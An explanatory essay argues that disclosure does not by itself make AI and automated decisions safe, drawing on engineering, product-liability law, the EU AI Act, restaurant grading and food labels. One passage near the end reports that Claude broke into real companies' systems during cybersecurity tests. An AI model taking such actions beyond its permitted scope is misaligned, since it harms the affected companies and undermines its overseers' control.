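# Can Transparency Substitute for Safety in AI Systems? Disclosure, Explanation and the Power to Contest Automated Decisions

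## What do transparency, explanation, contestation and safety mean?

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), transparency means making information about a system or its decisions available to people outside the organisation that runs it. Disclosure is the act of releasing that information, by choice or because a law requires it. Both terms come up most often around high-stakes automated decisions, which software makes or largely determines and which seriously affect a person's money, work, health, liberty or rights. Examples include a bank's software turning down a loan or a welfare office's software stopping a payment. The decision subject is the person the decision is about, who often did not choose the system and cannot avoid it. The decision-maker is the organisation that uses the system and answers for the result.

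Disclosure is the most common demand people make of AI systems. The survey *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) found transparency in 73 of 84 sets of ethics guidelines, more than any other principle. Non-maleficence, under which the survey counted safety and the prevention of harm, appeared in 60. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2025 Trends in U.S. State AI Legislation* (2025), which covers 210 state bills affecting private companies, the bills that passed or drew most attention also favoured transparency over duties about how a business governs its systems. The think tank suggests that transparency was easier to pass while lawmakers worried about innovation and competitiveness.

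Colorado openly replaced safety requirements with transparency requirements. Its 2024 AI Act imposed a duty of care against algorithmic discrimination and required annual impact assessments and a risk management programme. In May 2026, before the act took effect, the governor signed a replacement that drops all three. *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2026) describes the new law as centred on transparency about the use of the technology. The law does still let people ask for a human review of a bad outcome. The European Union's timetable has had a similar effect. The law firm Cobalt notes that the AI Act's transparency duties under Article 50 apply from 2 August 2026, while legislators have postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems until December 2027.

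Transparency is easily mistaken for protection. When seven leading AI companies promised the White House more openness in July 2023, Graham, in *Disclosure Dilemmas*, saw another instance of governments' "optimistic faith" that more information would keep the public safe. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warns that if AI does cause harm, transparency alone neither repairs it nor prevents further harm. Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI*, however, argues that where no binding rules exist, transparency is the only workable check on AI companies, because it lets outside experts find flaws in the companies' safety tests. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, since an expert reading a test report has quite different information from a borrower reading a refusal letter.

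### Notice, documentation and reasons

The simplest kind of transparency is notifying the decision subject that a system is in use, ideally before the decision is made. She can then ask for more information or, if she has a choice of bank or employer, go elsewhere. But she cannot tell from the notice whether the system is any good.

Documentation describes the system as a whole, including its purpose, its training data, its test results and where it is known to fail. A common form is the model card, a short document that reports a model's performance and the value judgements behind its design. Buyers, auditors, regulators and researchers can use such documents because they have the training to question them and sometimes the means to run their own tests, but an ordinary borrower mostly cannot. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) notes that technical people largely produce these documents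 for other technical people. Even a borrower who understood every line would learn only how the system performs over thousands of applicants, and nothing about her own file.

Most people use "explanation" to mean an account, given to a person, of how or why the decision-maker reached a particular decision about them. This is the only kind of transparency that covers the individual case, but it does not reveal patterns across cases. A woman refused by a bank cannot tell from her own letter whether the bank refuses women more often than men. Seeing such a pattern requires access to many decisions, and, as *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) observes in discussing content moderation, it requires a form of transparency designed for a different audience.

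Colorado's new statute, *Senate Bill 26-189*, contains a version of each. Consumers get a notice that the technology is in use, which can be just a prominent public posting or a link. Developers must give businesses that deploy their systems documentation of intended uses, training data and known limitations, but they don't have to publish it. Within thirty days of an adverse outcome, the consumer gets a plain-language description of the decision and the technology's role in it. Technical auditors divide the subject in much the same way. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) has separate checks for explained outputs, model cards and notices that a person is dealing with an AI system.

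*Transparency as Answerability* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026) brings these kinds under one definition, in which a system is transparent to a person in a certain role to the extent that its structure can settle the questions that person is entitled to ask. The paper develops this definition through a recruitment tool that a municipality was preparing to adopt. A rejected candidate wants to know why she was turned down, a recruiter how the scores came about, and an auditor whether all candidates were treated equally. One document will rarely answer all three. For some questions, neither the vendor nor the employer may have the answer. The candidate's question, for example, depends on both the model, which the vendor knows, and how the scores were used, which the employer knows. The definition deliberately leaves out whether the person would understand the answer, on the grounds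 that clear wording cannot help if the information does not exist.

So a law can produce plenty of information of the wrong kind. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this a "specification gap", meaning that the disclosures a policy requires would not achieve its stated goal.

### Safety belongs to all the cases

Safety here means a low probability and severity of harm from a system across all the cases it handles. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring California's 2024 AI Bills in AGORA* uses a definition that lists harm to life, health, property and the environment. For decisions about credit, work or welfare, the list must also include lost income, opportunities and rights.

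The words "all the cases" matter most. Suppose a benefits system decides 100,000 claims and gets 2,000 of them wrong. If good explanations help fifty people win a reversal, 1,950 wrong decisions still stand, many of them affecting people who never opened their decision letter.

A system can be completely transparent and still dangerous. Suppose a hospital publishes every line of a program that picks patients for extra care by predicting their future medical costs. Costs are a poor measure of illness, because the program will predict low costs for a very sick person on whom little has been spent in the past, and so won't pick them. Publication might prompt someone to object, but until the hospital changes the program, patients are as badly off as they would be if it were secret.

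An opaque system can also be reliable. Suppose a neural network looks for fractures in X-ray images, and nobody can follow its inner workings. Testers run it on 10,000 images it has never seen, for which the right diagnosis is known, and it misreads 100. Its error rate on new patients will then probably be near 1 per cent. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, describe this as the standard way of establishing reliability in machine learning. It relies entirely on the network's track record, so testers don't need to understand how the network works. But the test set must be large enough, and the new patients must resemble those in the test set. If the hospital buys a different scanner, or the network had been relying on some accidental mark in the images, the 1 per cent rate may no longer hold.

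Whether a system is safe is also a separate question from whether outsiders have good reason to believe it is. The fracture network would be just as reliable if the hospital withheld the test results, but patients and regulators would have only the hospital's assurance of that.

Some researchers define safety more broadly. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) describes a safer system as one whose errors remain visible, contestable, containable and recoverable. This standard is attractive for designers because no system is free of errors. But if "safe" partly means open to challenge, then being open to challenge makes a system safer by definition, whether or not challenges reduce harm. The narrower definition lets us ask whether they do.

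### A score, a threshold and a refused loan

Many automated decisions have two steps. Software first turns a person's data into a number, and a cut-off then turns the number into a yes or a no. Here is a small invented example. A bank scores loan applicants like this:

Score = 300 + 4 × income − 3 × debt share + 10 × years in job

Income is in thousands of euros, and debt share is a percentage of income. The bank lends to anyone who scores 400 or more. One applicant's file shows an income of 30, a debt share of 40 and 5 years in her job. Her score is 300 + 120 − 120 + 50 = 350, which is 50 points short, so the bank refuses her.

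*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form of such a decision. A decision function *f* assigns a number *f(x)* to each person's data *x*. The person gets the loan if *f(x)* is at least a threshold *t*, and is refused otherwise. In the bank's case, *f*(30, 40, 5) = 350 and *t* = 400.

The threshold is a separate choice from the formula. If the bank raised it to 450, fewer of its borrowers would default, assuming the score tracks repayment at all, but the bank would also turn away more people who would have repaid. The threshold also discards information, because an applicant with 399 points gets the same "no" as one with 200.

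Real credit models use many more inputs, and a model learned from past data may have no formula that a person could read. Researchers have therefore built separate methods for explaining individual results. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) confirms that European law classifies AI systems for evaluating people's creditworthiness as high-risk.

The invented bank is about as transparent as a lender could be. The applicant can redo the sum on the back of the letter and find it correct. But she still does not know whether the formula predicts who repays, or whether the figures 30, 40 and 5 are accurate.

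### Justification, recourse and contestation

What she needs next depends on what she wants to do, and Huang and Grote sort explanations by such purposes.

Justification concerns the use of the system as a whole, for everyone it might decide about. The bank needs good grounds for running this formula on anybody. It needs evidence from the records of thousands of borrowers that the formula is reliable, and it needs moral grounds, which cover whether the factors are legitimate and whether the system treats groups fairly. The burden of proof falls on the developers and the decision-maker. Because an ordinary applicant cannot validate a credit model, Huang and Grote propose a division of labour, much like the one behind public trust in science, in which experts test and audit the system and the public is entitled to assurance that they have done so properly. Of the three purposes, justification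 is the closest to safety, since both consider all the cases.

Recourse means changing one's own circumstances to get a better decision next time, taking the past decision as correct. With an income of 42,500 euros and everything else the same, the applicant would have scored exactly 400. This is a counterfactual explanation, a statement of how her data would have had to differ for the decision to change, and it gives her a target. Philosophers who defend recourse say that people can plan their lives only if they can work out how to avoid a bad outcome, and that advice helps them do this only if they can act on it. Telling a job applicant that she would have got an interview if she had been three years younger doesn't help her. Recourse also assumes a cooperative setting, in which the applicant accepts that the decision was sound and that the advice matches how the system works.

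Contestation means challenging a past decision that one suspects is wrong and seeking to have it reversed. On Huang and Grote's account, a decision is contestable when the person it concerns receives information that can support a demand to revoke it, where "revoke" can mean reviewing the decision, correcting it or running the procedure again. They require only enough evidence to trigger a review, not enough to overturn the result. For example, a payslip that contradicts the income in the bank's file would be sufficient, as would a sign that the bank had relied on a factor the law forbids.

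The relationship is now adversarial, because the applicant has to find the error and the bank, which holds the information, may lose money or reputation if she does. The sentence about 42,500 euros, which was useful for recourse, helps her little here because it assumes the figures in her file are correct. Huang and Grote add that the facts most useful for contesting a decision tend to be things like race, sex or age, which a person cannot readily change, whereas recourse is only about what she can change. One explanation will seldom serve both purposes, and an organisation that can choose which to send has a reason to prefer advice over an explanation that helps the applicant contest the decision.

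Huang and Grote define contestability narrowly. Other writers include the procedure for contesting a decision, with a human who can step in. Leaving the procedure out makes it easier to see what information contributes by itself, but a person may then have everything Huang and Grote ask for and nobody to bring it to. She would still need human review, meaning reconsideration by someone with the authority and information to change the decision.

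International policy tends to treat these concepts together. The OECD's *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, one of the intergovernmental organisation's principles for trustworthy AI, says its purpose is that people "understand when they are engaging with [AI systems] and can challenge outcomes". It asks those who build and run AI systems to foster a general understanding of them and to make people aware when they are dealing with one. Where feasible and useful, they should also explain the factors and logic behind a result, and they should give people adversely affected by a system the information to challenge its result. The accompanying commentary says that transparency does not generally extend to source code or proprietary datasets, and that requiring explainability may reduce the accuracy of some systems.

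The principle is therefore meant to give applicants the information they need to challenge a decision, but it does not specify who must hear the challenge or what must happen if the applicant is right. The OECD has separate principles for accountability and for robustness, security and safety.

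## Why does telling people about a risk not remove it?

The argument that disclosure does not by itself make a system safe has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Disclosure changes what people know about a system, and leaves what the system does as it was.
2. Knowing about a risk lowers harm only if someone who knows can act on it, and does.
3. Decision subjects often cannot refuse the system, switch to another one or repair it.
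4. Disclosure to decision subjects will therefore often leave the harm about as large as before.

Disclosure leaves a system as it was, almost by definition. A hospital can publish its program for picking patients and go on using it unchanged. Some firms have fixed their systems first because they knew they would have to publish. Disclosure gave those firms a motive, but the repair protects people, and it would protect them equally well if nobody read the publication.

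The person who acts on the information need not be the person the decision is about. An auditor who finds a fault in published test results and can make the bank correct it protects every later applicant, while an applicant who finds an error in her own file usually protects only herself. An explanation alone may ease an applicant's distress at not knowing why she was refused, but she still has no loan.

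Some people can avoid an automated decision more easily than others. A borrower can try another bank, although that bank may buy the same credit report. A job applicant can avoid an employer that screens with software, but only by giving up the chance of that job. A welfare claimant has one welfare office, and a defendant cannot pick a court that uses a different risk score. None of them can fix the model, and usually they can at most get their own data corrected. The argument that disclosure does not remove risk is therefore weakest for borrowers in a competitive market who learn about a lender's system before they apply. Even they would need to know how often each lender makes mistakes about people like them.

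### Design first, then guards, then warnings

Engineers who design machinery follow a settled order for dealing with a hazard, and telling people about it comes last. The order is set out in ISO 12100, the international standard for machine safety, which Standards Malaysia's *Safety of machinery* (2012) reproduces as a national standard. The designer first tries to remove the hazard, which the standard defines as a potential source of harm, or reduce the risk through the machine's design, for instance by making a gap too narrow for a hand. If that is impracticable or insufficient, the designer adds guards and protective devices. The designer uses "information for use", which includes warnings, instructions and advice on training, only for the risk that remains. The standard forbids substituting information for the earlier steps. ISO is now revising the standard, and DIN's *Safety of machinery*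 (2026) lists a draft that was open to public comment until 14 September 2026.

The order exists because protection that is part of the machine will probably keep working, whereas guards can fail, workers can get round them, and people may not follow instructions. ISO 12100 treats information as part of the designer's contribution to safety, but notes that it is effective only when the user acts on it. Designers must also allow for the relatively low reliability of any measure that depends on attention, skill or correct behaviour.

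Workplace safety officials apply the same principle with a longer list. The *Hierarchy of Controls* from the CDC, the US public health agency, ranks five kinds of measure: eliminating the hazard, substituting something safer, engineering controls such as barriers and ventilation, administrative controls such as training and job rotation, and protective equipment. The agency considers the first three more effective because they need little action from workers. It says engineering controls can cost more at the start but tend to cost less to run, especially when they protect many people. The same cost argument applies to software that decides thousands of cases, because one correction covers them all.

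Researchers have begun to apply the order to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) recommends eliminating hazards where developers can, and otherwise making them less likely or less severe, for example with guardrails added after training. Elimination is hard here. According to the paper, training a model on human preferences still leaves a risk of harmful output. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also arranges safety measures by the level at which they reduce risk, but notes that measures so specific to AI leave less room for existing standards. For a high-stakes decision, however, an organisation can eliminate the hazard by choosing not to automate the decision, a simple option that machine designers rarely have.

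### A tyre label and a refusal letter

Roberto Martinez was fitting a 16-inch tyre to a 16.5-inch wheel rim when the tyre exploded. A label on the tyre, with a picture of a worker thrown into the air, warned never to combine those sizes. The Texas Supreme Court's *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998) records that he ignored every warning on the label, but also gives some reasons. He believed the rim was 16 inches because he had taken a 16-inch tyre off it, and his employer had not made available a working mounting machine, which the label called for.

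The family's expert testified that a stronger bead, the wire-reinforced edge that holds a tyre to its rim, would have prevented the injury. Competitors began using such beads between 1977 and 1982, and Goodrich adopted the design in 1991, a year after it made this tyre. One of Goodrich's own engineers agreed at trial that people may miss a warning but will always encounter the design. The dissenting judges pointed out that few reported accidents involved tyres with this label, which the majority accepted was relevant. That is some evidence that the label worked for other people, but the label could not help a worker who had mistaken the size of the rim.

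The bank with the cut-off of 400 points could harm its applicant in a similar way. Suppose it finds people's debts by matching names and dates of birth, and half the debt in her file belongs to a namesake. Her true debt share is 20 per cent, so her score should be 300 + 120 − 60 + 50 = 410, and she should get the loan. The file shows 40 per cent, so she scores 350 and the bank refuses her. The bank could remove most of the hazard by matching on tax numbers. It could add a guard by having the software hold any refusal for an employee to check if the debt figure conflicts with what the applicant declared. Or it could warn applicants in the refusal letter that its records may contain errors.

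Like Martinez, the applicant is reasonably mistaken. She believes the bank's figures are her own. She may also lack a copy of the file, which is her equivalent of the mounting machine. Martinez could have stopped before inflating the tyre, but she gets her warning after the refusal, when someone else may already have bought the flat she wanted.

A warning can fail at several steps, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 1,000 applicants lose a loan each year because of mistaken matches. Of these, 60 per cent read the warning, half of the readers check their records, half of those who check spot the error, and 80 per cent of those who spot it get it corrected in time. The warning then protects 1,000 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 120 people. A letter so clear that everybody read it would raise the number only to 200, because the other 800 would still not check their records, miss the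 error or fail to get it corrected in time. If matching on tax numbers prevented nine mistakes in ten, it would protect 900 people without requiring them to read anything.

### Can information be part of a safe design?

An engineer might object that this separates information from safety too sharply, because a medicine would be dangerous without the dose printed on its bottle.

Medical device specialists disagree about whether giving users information can count as reducing risk. A 2012 European annex to ISO 14971, the risk management standard for such devices, barred manufacturers from claiming extra risk reduction for the information they gave users. The certification company LRQA reads this to mean that a manufacturer should not lower a device's risk score for adding only a label or warning. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, replies that there is no general ban on reducing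 risk through information, and that much depends on the type of information. Instructions for correct use differ from statements about residual risk, which is the risk that remains after all protective measures. ISO's *Medical devices* (2013), a guidance document since withdrawn, likewise distinguished "information for safety" from "disclosure of residual risk".

Telling people about a risk can reduce it when they learn how to avoid the harm. A dose instruction makes harm less likely by changing how the patient takes the medicine. But if a welfare office announces that 2 per cent of its decisions are wrong, a claimant still has to find out whether hers is one of them.

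How much it helps to display an AI system's uncertainty depends on who sees it. Suppose a network that looks for fractures shows a radiologist a result with only 55 per cent confidence. She has the image, the training and the authority to overrule it, so the number may well prevent a misdiagnosis. The hospital could also have the software withhold every result below 90 per cent until a radiologist has looked, a safeguard that would not depend on her noticing the number. Printing the same 55 per cent in the patient's letter would protect him much less, because he cannot reread the X-ray and can at most ask for someone who will. Information can therefore make a system safer, mainly when it goes to people who operate the system or can correct it.

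### Warnings and design in the law

American product liability law once gave warnings much more weight. The Restatement of Torts is a summary of the law by legal scholars and practitioners at the American Law Institute, and many courts adopt its rules. Under comment j of the second Restatement, from 1965, a seller who gave a warning could assume that people would heed it, and a product that was safe if they did was not defective. Goodrich relied on this comment to defend its tyre.

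The Texas Supreme Court refused to follow it and sided with the newer Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability. Comment l to section 2 requires the safer design whenever a maker can reasonably adopt it and a warning would leave a significant part of the risk. The reasons resemble the engineers': a warning may not reach users, and users may be inattentive or have too little motive to comply. The comment states, "Warnings are not, however, a substitute for the provision of a reasonably safe design." In its example, a worker slips from the back step of a garbage truck and loses a foot in the machinery, beside a large red sign telling him to keep his feet away. He did not mean to disobey the sign, so a better one would not have prevented the injury, but a safety guard might have.

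Under Comment l, adequate warnings are still normally enough to make a product reasonably safe when no reasonable alternative design exists. The Texas court also kept the warning as one factor for a jury to weigh.

By this reasoning the bank's sentence about possible errors would be a poor defence, since matching on tax numbers is an ordinary precaution. But she could not sue under these rules, because the section of the second Restatement that Texas had adopted covers only physical harm to people and property, and a refused loan is neither. Europe's new Product Liability Directive has the same gap. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024). Under one recital (part of the explanatory preamble) in the text from the Council of the European Union, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Under another,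 purely economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination, which are the typical harms of a bad automated decision, are not by themselves grounds for liability.

The EU's AI Act covers more of them, because its rules for high-risk systems extend to risks to fundamental rights as well as health and safety. The European Commission's *Article 9* gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, though the duties for stand-alone systems such as credit scoring do not yet apply. Article 9(5) sets out what the provider, meaning the developer, must ensure:

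- (a) the elimination or reduction of risks through design and development, as far as is technically feasible
- (b) where appropriate, mitigation and control measures for risks that the provider cannot eliminate
- (c) the information that Article 13 requires and, where appropriate, training for deployers, who are the organisations using the system

The article follows the same order as the engineers, although it lacks ISO 12100's express ban on substitution. The provider must do all three, so a thorough manual does not excuse a design that the provider could feasibly have improved. The provider must also test the system before release against measures and thresholds set in advance, which can reveal a bad system even if no outsider sees the results.

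The information in point (c) is meant for deployers. That makes sense because a bank, unlike an applicant, can change how it uses a score, but it means that Article 9(5) does not itself give the applicant any information. Article 9(3) narrows the duty further, to risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. If a welfare office buys a well-designed system and then dismisses the staff who checked its results, the resulting danger probably falls outside the provider's duty under Article 9.

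### When does a person accept the risk?

People do choose risks knowingly, and the law gives their choices some weight. In passages that the Texas Supreme Court quoted, the third Restatement lists the range of consumer choice among the factors in judging a product's design. An informed applicant might likewise accept a 2 per cent chance of a wrong decision in return for a faster answer or a cheaper loan.

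Her acceptance may make it fair for the bank to expose her to that risk, but it does not make the risk smaller. A climber who signs a waiver is still as likely to fall. Consent can therefore help justify a system to the people who chose it without making the system any safer.

Consent to a risk is real only if the person knows the risk in terms that matter to her choice, has a tolerable alternative, and can refuse without a penalty that leaves her no option. Suppose a bank offers a decision by software in a minute or by a loan officer in a week, on the same terms, and publishes the error rate of each. An applicant who picks the software has accepted its risk. But if a welfare office makes a claimant tick "I agree to automated processing" before it will consider her rent payment, her consent is nominal, however clear the wording, because she can't refuse without losing the payment. Consent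 is also nominal when an organisation infers it from a public notice the person never saw.

In many cases, people have only a partial choice about whether to accept a risk. A job seeker who can apply to fifty employers has a real choice if only one of them screens with software, but less choice with each additional employer that buys the same product. Consent also covers only the person who gives it. If software wrongly stops a mother's benefit, her children lose the money too, even though they were never asked to consent.

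When people cannot refuse a risk, someone else decides how much of it they will bear. Article 9(5) of the EU AI Act requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable", but does not specify who makes that judgment. In *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, written while the law was still in draft, Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) argued that such judgments inevitably involve values, so regulators and affected people should have a say in them. They expected developers to certify most systems themselves. The European Parliament had proposed involving experts and outside stakeholders in the design "when relevant", but the final Article 9(5) does not include that proposal. Providers must consider whether a system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups, but Article 9 does not require them to consult anyone in those groups.

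## When has disclosure made systems safer?

Customers, journalists, researchers, regulators, judges and a firm's own staff can sometimes use disclosed information to make a system safer, but they need different things from it.

### Who can act on what they learn?

Customers can respond to disclosure by taking their business elsewhere. According to Graham, the American rules on nutrition labels, car safety ratings and company financial reports are all based on the idea that standardised, comparable information will guide people's choices and so lead companies to make better products. This works only if people get the information before they choose, have a tolerable alternative, and act on the information in large enough numbers for the supplier to notice.

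Suppose two banks each decide 50,000 loan applications a year. One wrongly refuses 2 per cent of its applicants and the other 5 per cent, for a total of 3,500 mistakes. If both publish their rates and 10,000 people move to the better bank, the total falls to 3,200. If publication instead alarms the worse bank into cutting its rate to 2 per cent, the total falls to 2,000, and most of the people spared never compared the banks. In this example, the bank's response prevents more mistakes than applicants' switching does.

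A firm may respond before it loses any customers, because bad publicity embarrasses its staff and worries its investors. The makers of face-analysis software are an example. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) measured how often software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ got people's sex wrong in photographs, and found by far the highest error rates for darker-skinned women. When Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing*, the three companies' error rates for those women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31.4 and 22.5 per cent of darker-skinned women. Publicity probably contributed to the improvement, given the timing and the gap between the companies that had been named and those that hadn't. But the named companies might have improved anyway, and they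 may have tuned their software to a test they knew about.

The companies had not disclosed those error rates. Outsiders could measure them because anyone could send photographs to the software. People outside a bank or a welfare office usually cannot test its systems this way, so researchers need the organisation to give them access, permission to publish, and a contact who will read what they send. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) recount in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* that these arrangements took decades to develop in computer security. Companies once met reports of flaws in their products with hostility, but many now invite such reports, and some pay for them.

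Regulators and courts can order a firm to change if they can check its disclosures and have the power and staff to act on them. Such a system can take a long time to build. The American securities laws of 1933 and 1934 did not at first standardise company reports, and they left out railroads and banks. Felix Frankfurter, who advised President Roosevelt, called the reporting requirement "a modest first installment". According to Graham, shareholders and investors supported its expansion, and the companies themselves came to find the data useful. Accountants, auditors and rating agencies gained an interest in preserving the requirement, and Congress strengthened the rules after a series of crises.

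Preparing a disclosure can also lead a firm to find problems before any outsider reads it. In July 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported three incidents in which Claude had broken into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Staff had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company found a fourth in August. While assembling transcripts to share with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, it came across a set that its search had missed, and one of them contained another break-in, from January. Anthropic notified everyone affected, then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. A duty to publish a summary would probably not have had this effect, because staff could have written one without going back to the transcripts.

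### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

The best-known evidence for disclosure comes from restaurants. In January 1998 Los Angeles County began giving them cards to display in their windows, with an A for an inspection score of 90 or more out of 100, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79. Inspectors had scored restaurants before, but few diners saw the scores.

Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, compared Los Angeles with the rest of California before and after the city's restaurants began displaying hygiene grades. Inspection scores rose. Diners began to respond to hygiene, with takings rising by about 6 per cent at restaurants with an A and falling slightly at those with a C. Hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20 per cent relative to the rest of the state. Jin and Leslie argued that diners switching to cleaner restaurants could not explain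 the whole drop, so the restaurants themselves must have become cleaner. For years, advocates of disclosure cited the study as proof that a simple public label could prevent illness.

In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) extended the hospital data and added a second source, the illnesses that doctors must by law report to the state. They no longer found the 20 per cent fall. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state before Los Angeles introduced its cards, so illness there was unusually high in the "before" period and would have dropped even without them. If a hypothetical county normally has 100 admissions a month and an outbreak raises this to 125, the return to normal looks like a 20 per cent improvement.

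A comparison with the rest of California should account for statewide changes, but this outbreak was concentrated in the south. Ho and his colleagues therefore ran a placebo test on other Southern Californian counties, none of which had changed its grading. They treated these counties as if they had introduced grades in 1998 and found the same "effect".

The cards may still have had a small benefit that the reanalysis couldn't detect in such noisy data. The higher inspection scores could reflect cleaner kitchens or more lenient inspectors, since an inspector who knows that a restaurant will lose its A over one point may overlook a cracked tile. In an earlier study, *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), Ho found that nearly every restaurant in San Diego had an A, and that a good score in New York was a poor predictor of how clean the restaurant would be at its next inspection. New York's grades had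 also diverted inspectors from more serious hazards to grade disputes.

This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes notices will make automated decisions safer, because restaurants are close to an ideal case for disclosure. The information is a single letter on the door, a public official has checked it, and diners can usually eat elsewhere on the same street, whereas a loan applicant has none of these advantages.

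Food labels have a better record, mainly because manufacturers changed their products. *A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors and Industry Practices* (Shangguan et al., 2019) pooled 60 studies. Labelling was associated with a fall of about 7 per cent in the calories people consumed and about 64 per cent in the artificial trans fat in manufacturers' products. The trans fat figure comes from only a handful of studies, and manufacturers were under other pressures at the time. Even so, it fits the example of the two banks, because companies cut trans fat to avoid printing the amount on the label, and even shoppers who had never heard of it ate less of it.

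### Three fallacies in data transparency

Nutrition labels have inspired many proposals for AI, including rules that make developers describe their training data. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data. Shen and colleagues find three fallacies in such policies, each a different reason that disclosure can fail to protect people.

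Privacy is a clear example of the specification gap, where a required disclosure cannot achieve its stated goal. Under AB 2013, a developer must say whether its datasets include personal information. That may help someone who wants to avoid all products trained on such information, but it can't tell a particular woman whether her own medical blog was included. She would need what Shen and colleagues call membership access, the ability to submit a document and learn whether the developer trained on it. No current policy requires this. Fairness is even harder to assess through disclosure, because even a complete account of the data would not show whether the model treats people fairly. A developer can correct for unrepresentative data during training, or get a biased model from representative data.

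Disclosure laws can require more than anyone checks, which makes the food label an awkward model for AI. In random samples in 1994, the US Food and Drug Administration found that 48 per cent of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later gave up random sampling, as did the Department of Agriculture, and between 1998 and 2008 it won just two court injunctions over misleading labels. California's AB 2013 does not assign enforcement to any agency. The state's attorney general can probably sue under a general law on unfair competition, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. But a developer that admits to using copyrighted books may be inviting a much more expensive lawsuit, so disclosing little is the smaller financial risk.

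In their first filings, OpenAI and Google posted brief, general descriptions of their training data. Anthropic's was the most detailed, but Shen and colleagues judge that none is specific enough to protect personal data or copyright, or to change how companies train their models. xAI sued to block the law, arguing among other things that it forces companies to give away trade secrets. Legislators had also made the bill vaguer before passing it, changing "a description" of the data to "a high-level summary".

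Accurate and complete information may still change nothing, a problem known as the impact gap. American home buyers face some 50 disclosure forms, which have not curbed predatory lending. If every good language model has trained on most of the internet, a customer who objects to this has no good alternative. Companies can also comply in ways that defeat the purpose of disclosure. After a US law required labels to declare sesame as an allergen, more foods listed it, because companies were less likely to be penalised for declaring too much than too little. People with the allergy then had fewer foods to choose from.

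Shen and colleagues base their argument on the design of these rules and on experience in other fields. AB 2013 is too new for anyone to have measured its effects. The trans fat result also suggests that a weakly enforced label can work if a company would be ashamed to print the number on it. Shen and colleagues expect developers to use vague phrases such as "publicly available online content", which no company will be ashamed to print. They recommend writing disclosures for journalists, academics and non-profits, who can interpret them for everyone else.

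### Does it help to know that one is talking to an AI?

The European Union has required AI notices since 2 August 2026. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* explains that the provider of a chatbot or virtual assistant must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious from the context. Organisations that use software to read people's emotions, or to sort them by biometric traits, must also tell those people, with an exception for detecting and investigating crime. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so the enforcement gap is smaller in the EU than in California.

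It is much less clear whether such notices reduce harm. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) tested one in a field experiment, *Machines vs. Humans*, with more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company. Some got a sales call from a chatbot and others from a human. When the chatbot didn't identify itself, it sold as well as the company's proficient staff. When it disclosed at the start of the call that it was a chatbot, purchases fell by almost 80 per cent. Customers were reacting to the caller being a machine, since the notice gave them no information about whether the loan was a good one. Disclosure helped anyone the chatbot would otherwise have talked into a bad loan, but it may have hurt customers who needed the loan.

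In politics, labels seem to have less effect. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written arguments on policy. They told some participants that an AI was the author, some that it was a human expert, and some nothing. The arguments moved opinion by nearly 10 percentage points on average. The labels made no significant difference to this, although nearly all the participants who saw one believed it.

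Neither experiment measured harm, and the EU duty to identify chatbots is only four months old, so nobody yet knows whether it protects people. It should help most when people are deceived about what they are talking to, for example when someone would not have confided in an "adviser" had they known it was a chatbot. It can do little for a lonely user who knows a companion app is software and depends on it anyway. The duty also does not cover scoring programs that never interact with applicants.

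### Publishing a safety framework, or having it audited

The largest test of disclosure is now among frontier AI developers. For years, disclosure was voluntary, and developers did not always publish what they had promised. Transformer notes that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing any information about its safety tests, and that OpenAI never issued a system card, the usual safety document, for GPT-4.1. Three American states have since required disclosure by law.

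California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and the law protects employees who blow the whistle. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). It also requires a published framework, but developers must report incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation.

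The duty under SB 53 to follow the framework matters because it lets the state enforce a published document. But the developer writes the framework, and the law sets no limit on the risk the developer may accept, so a company with an undemanding framework can comply in full. In a reply reprinted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company argued for a stronger version of the bill than the one that passed.

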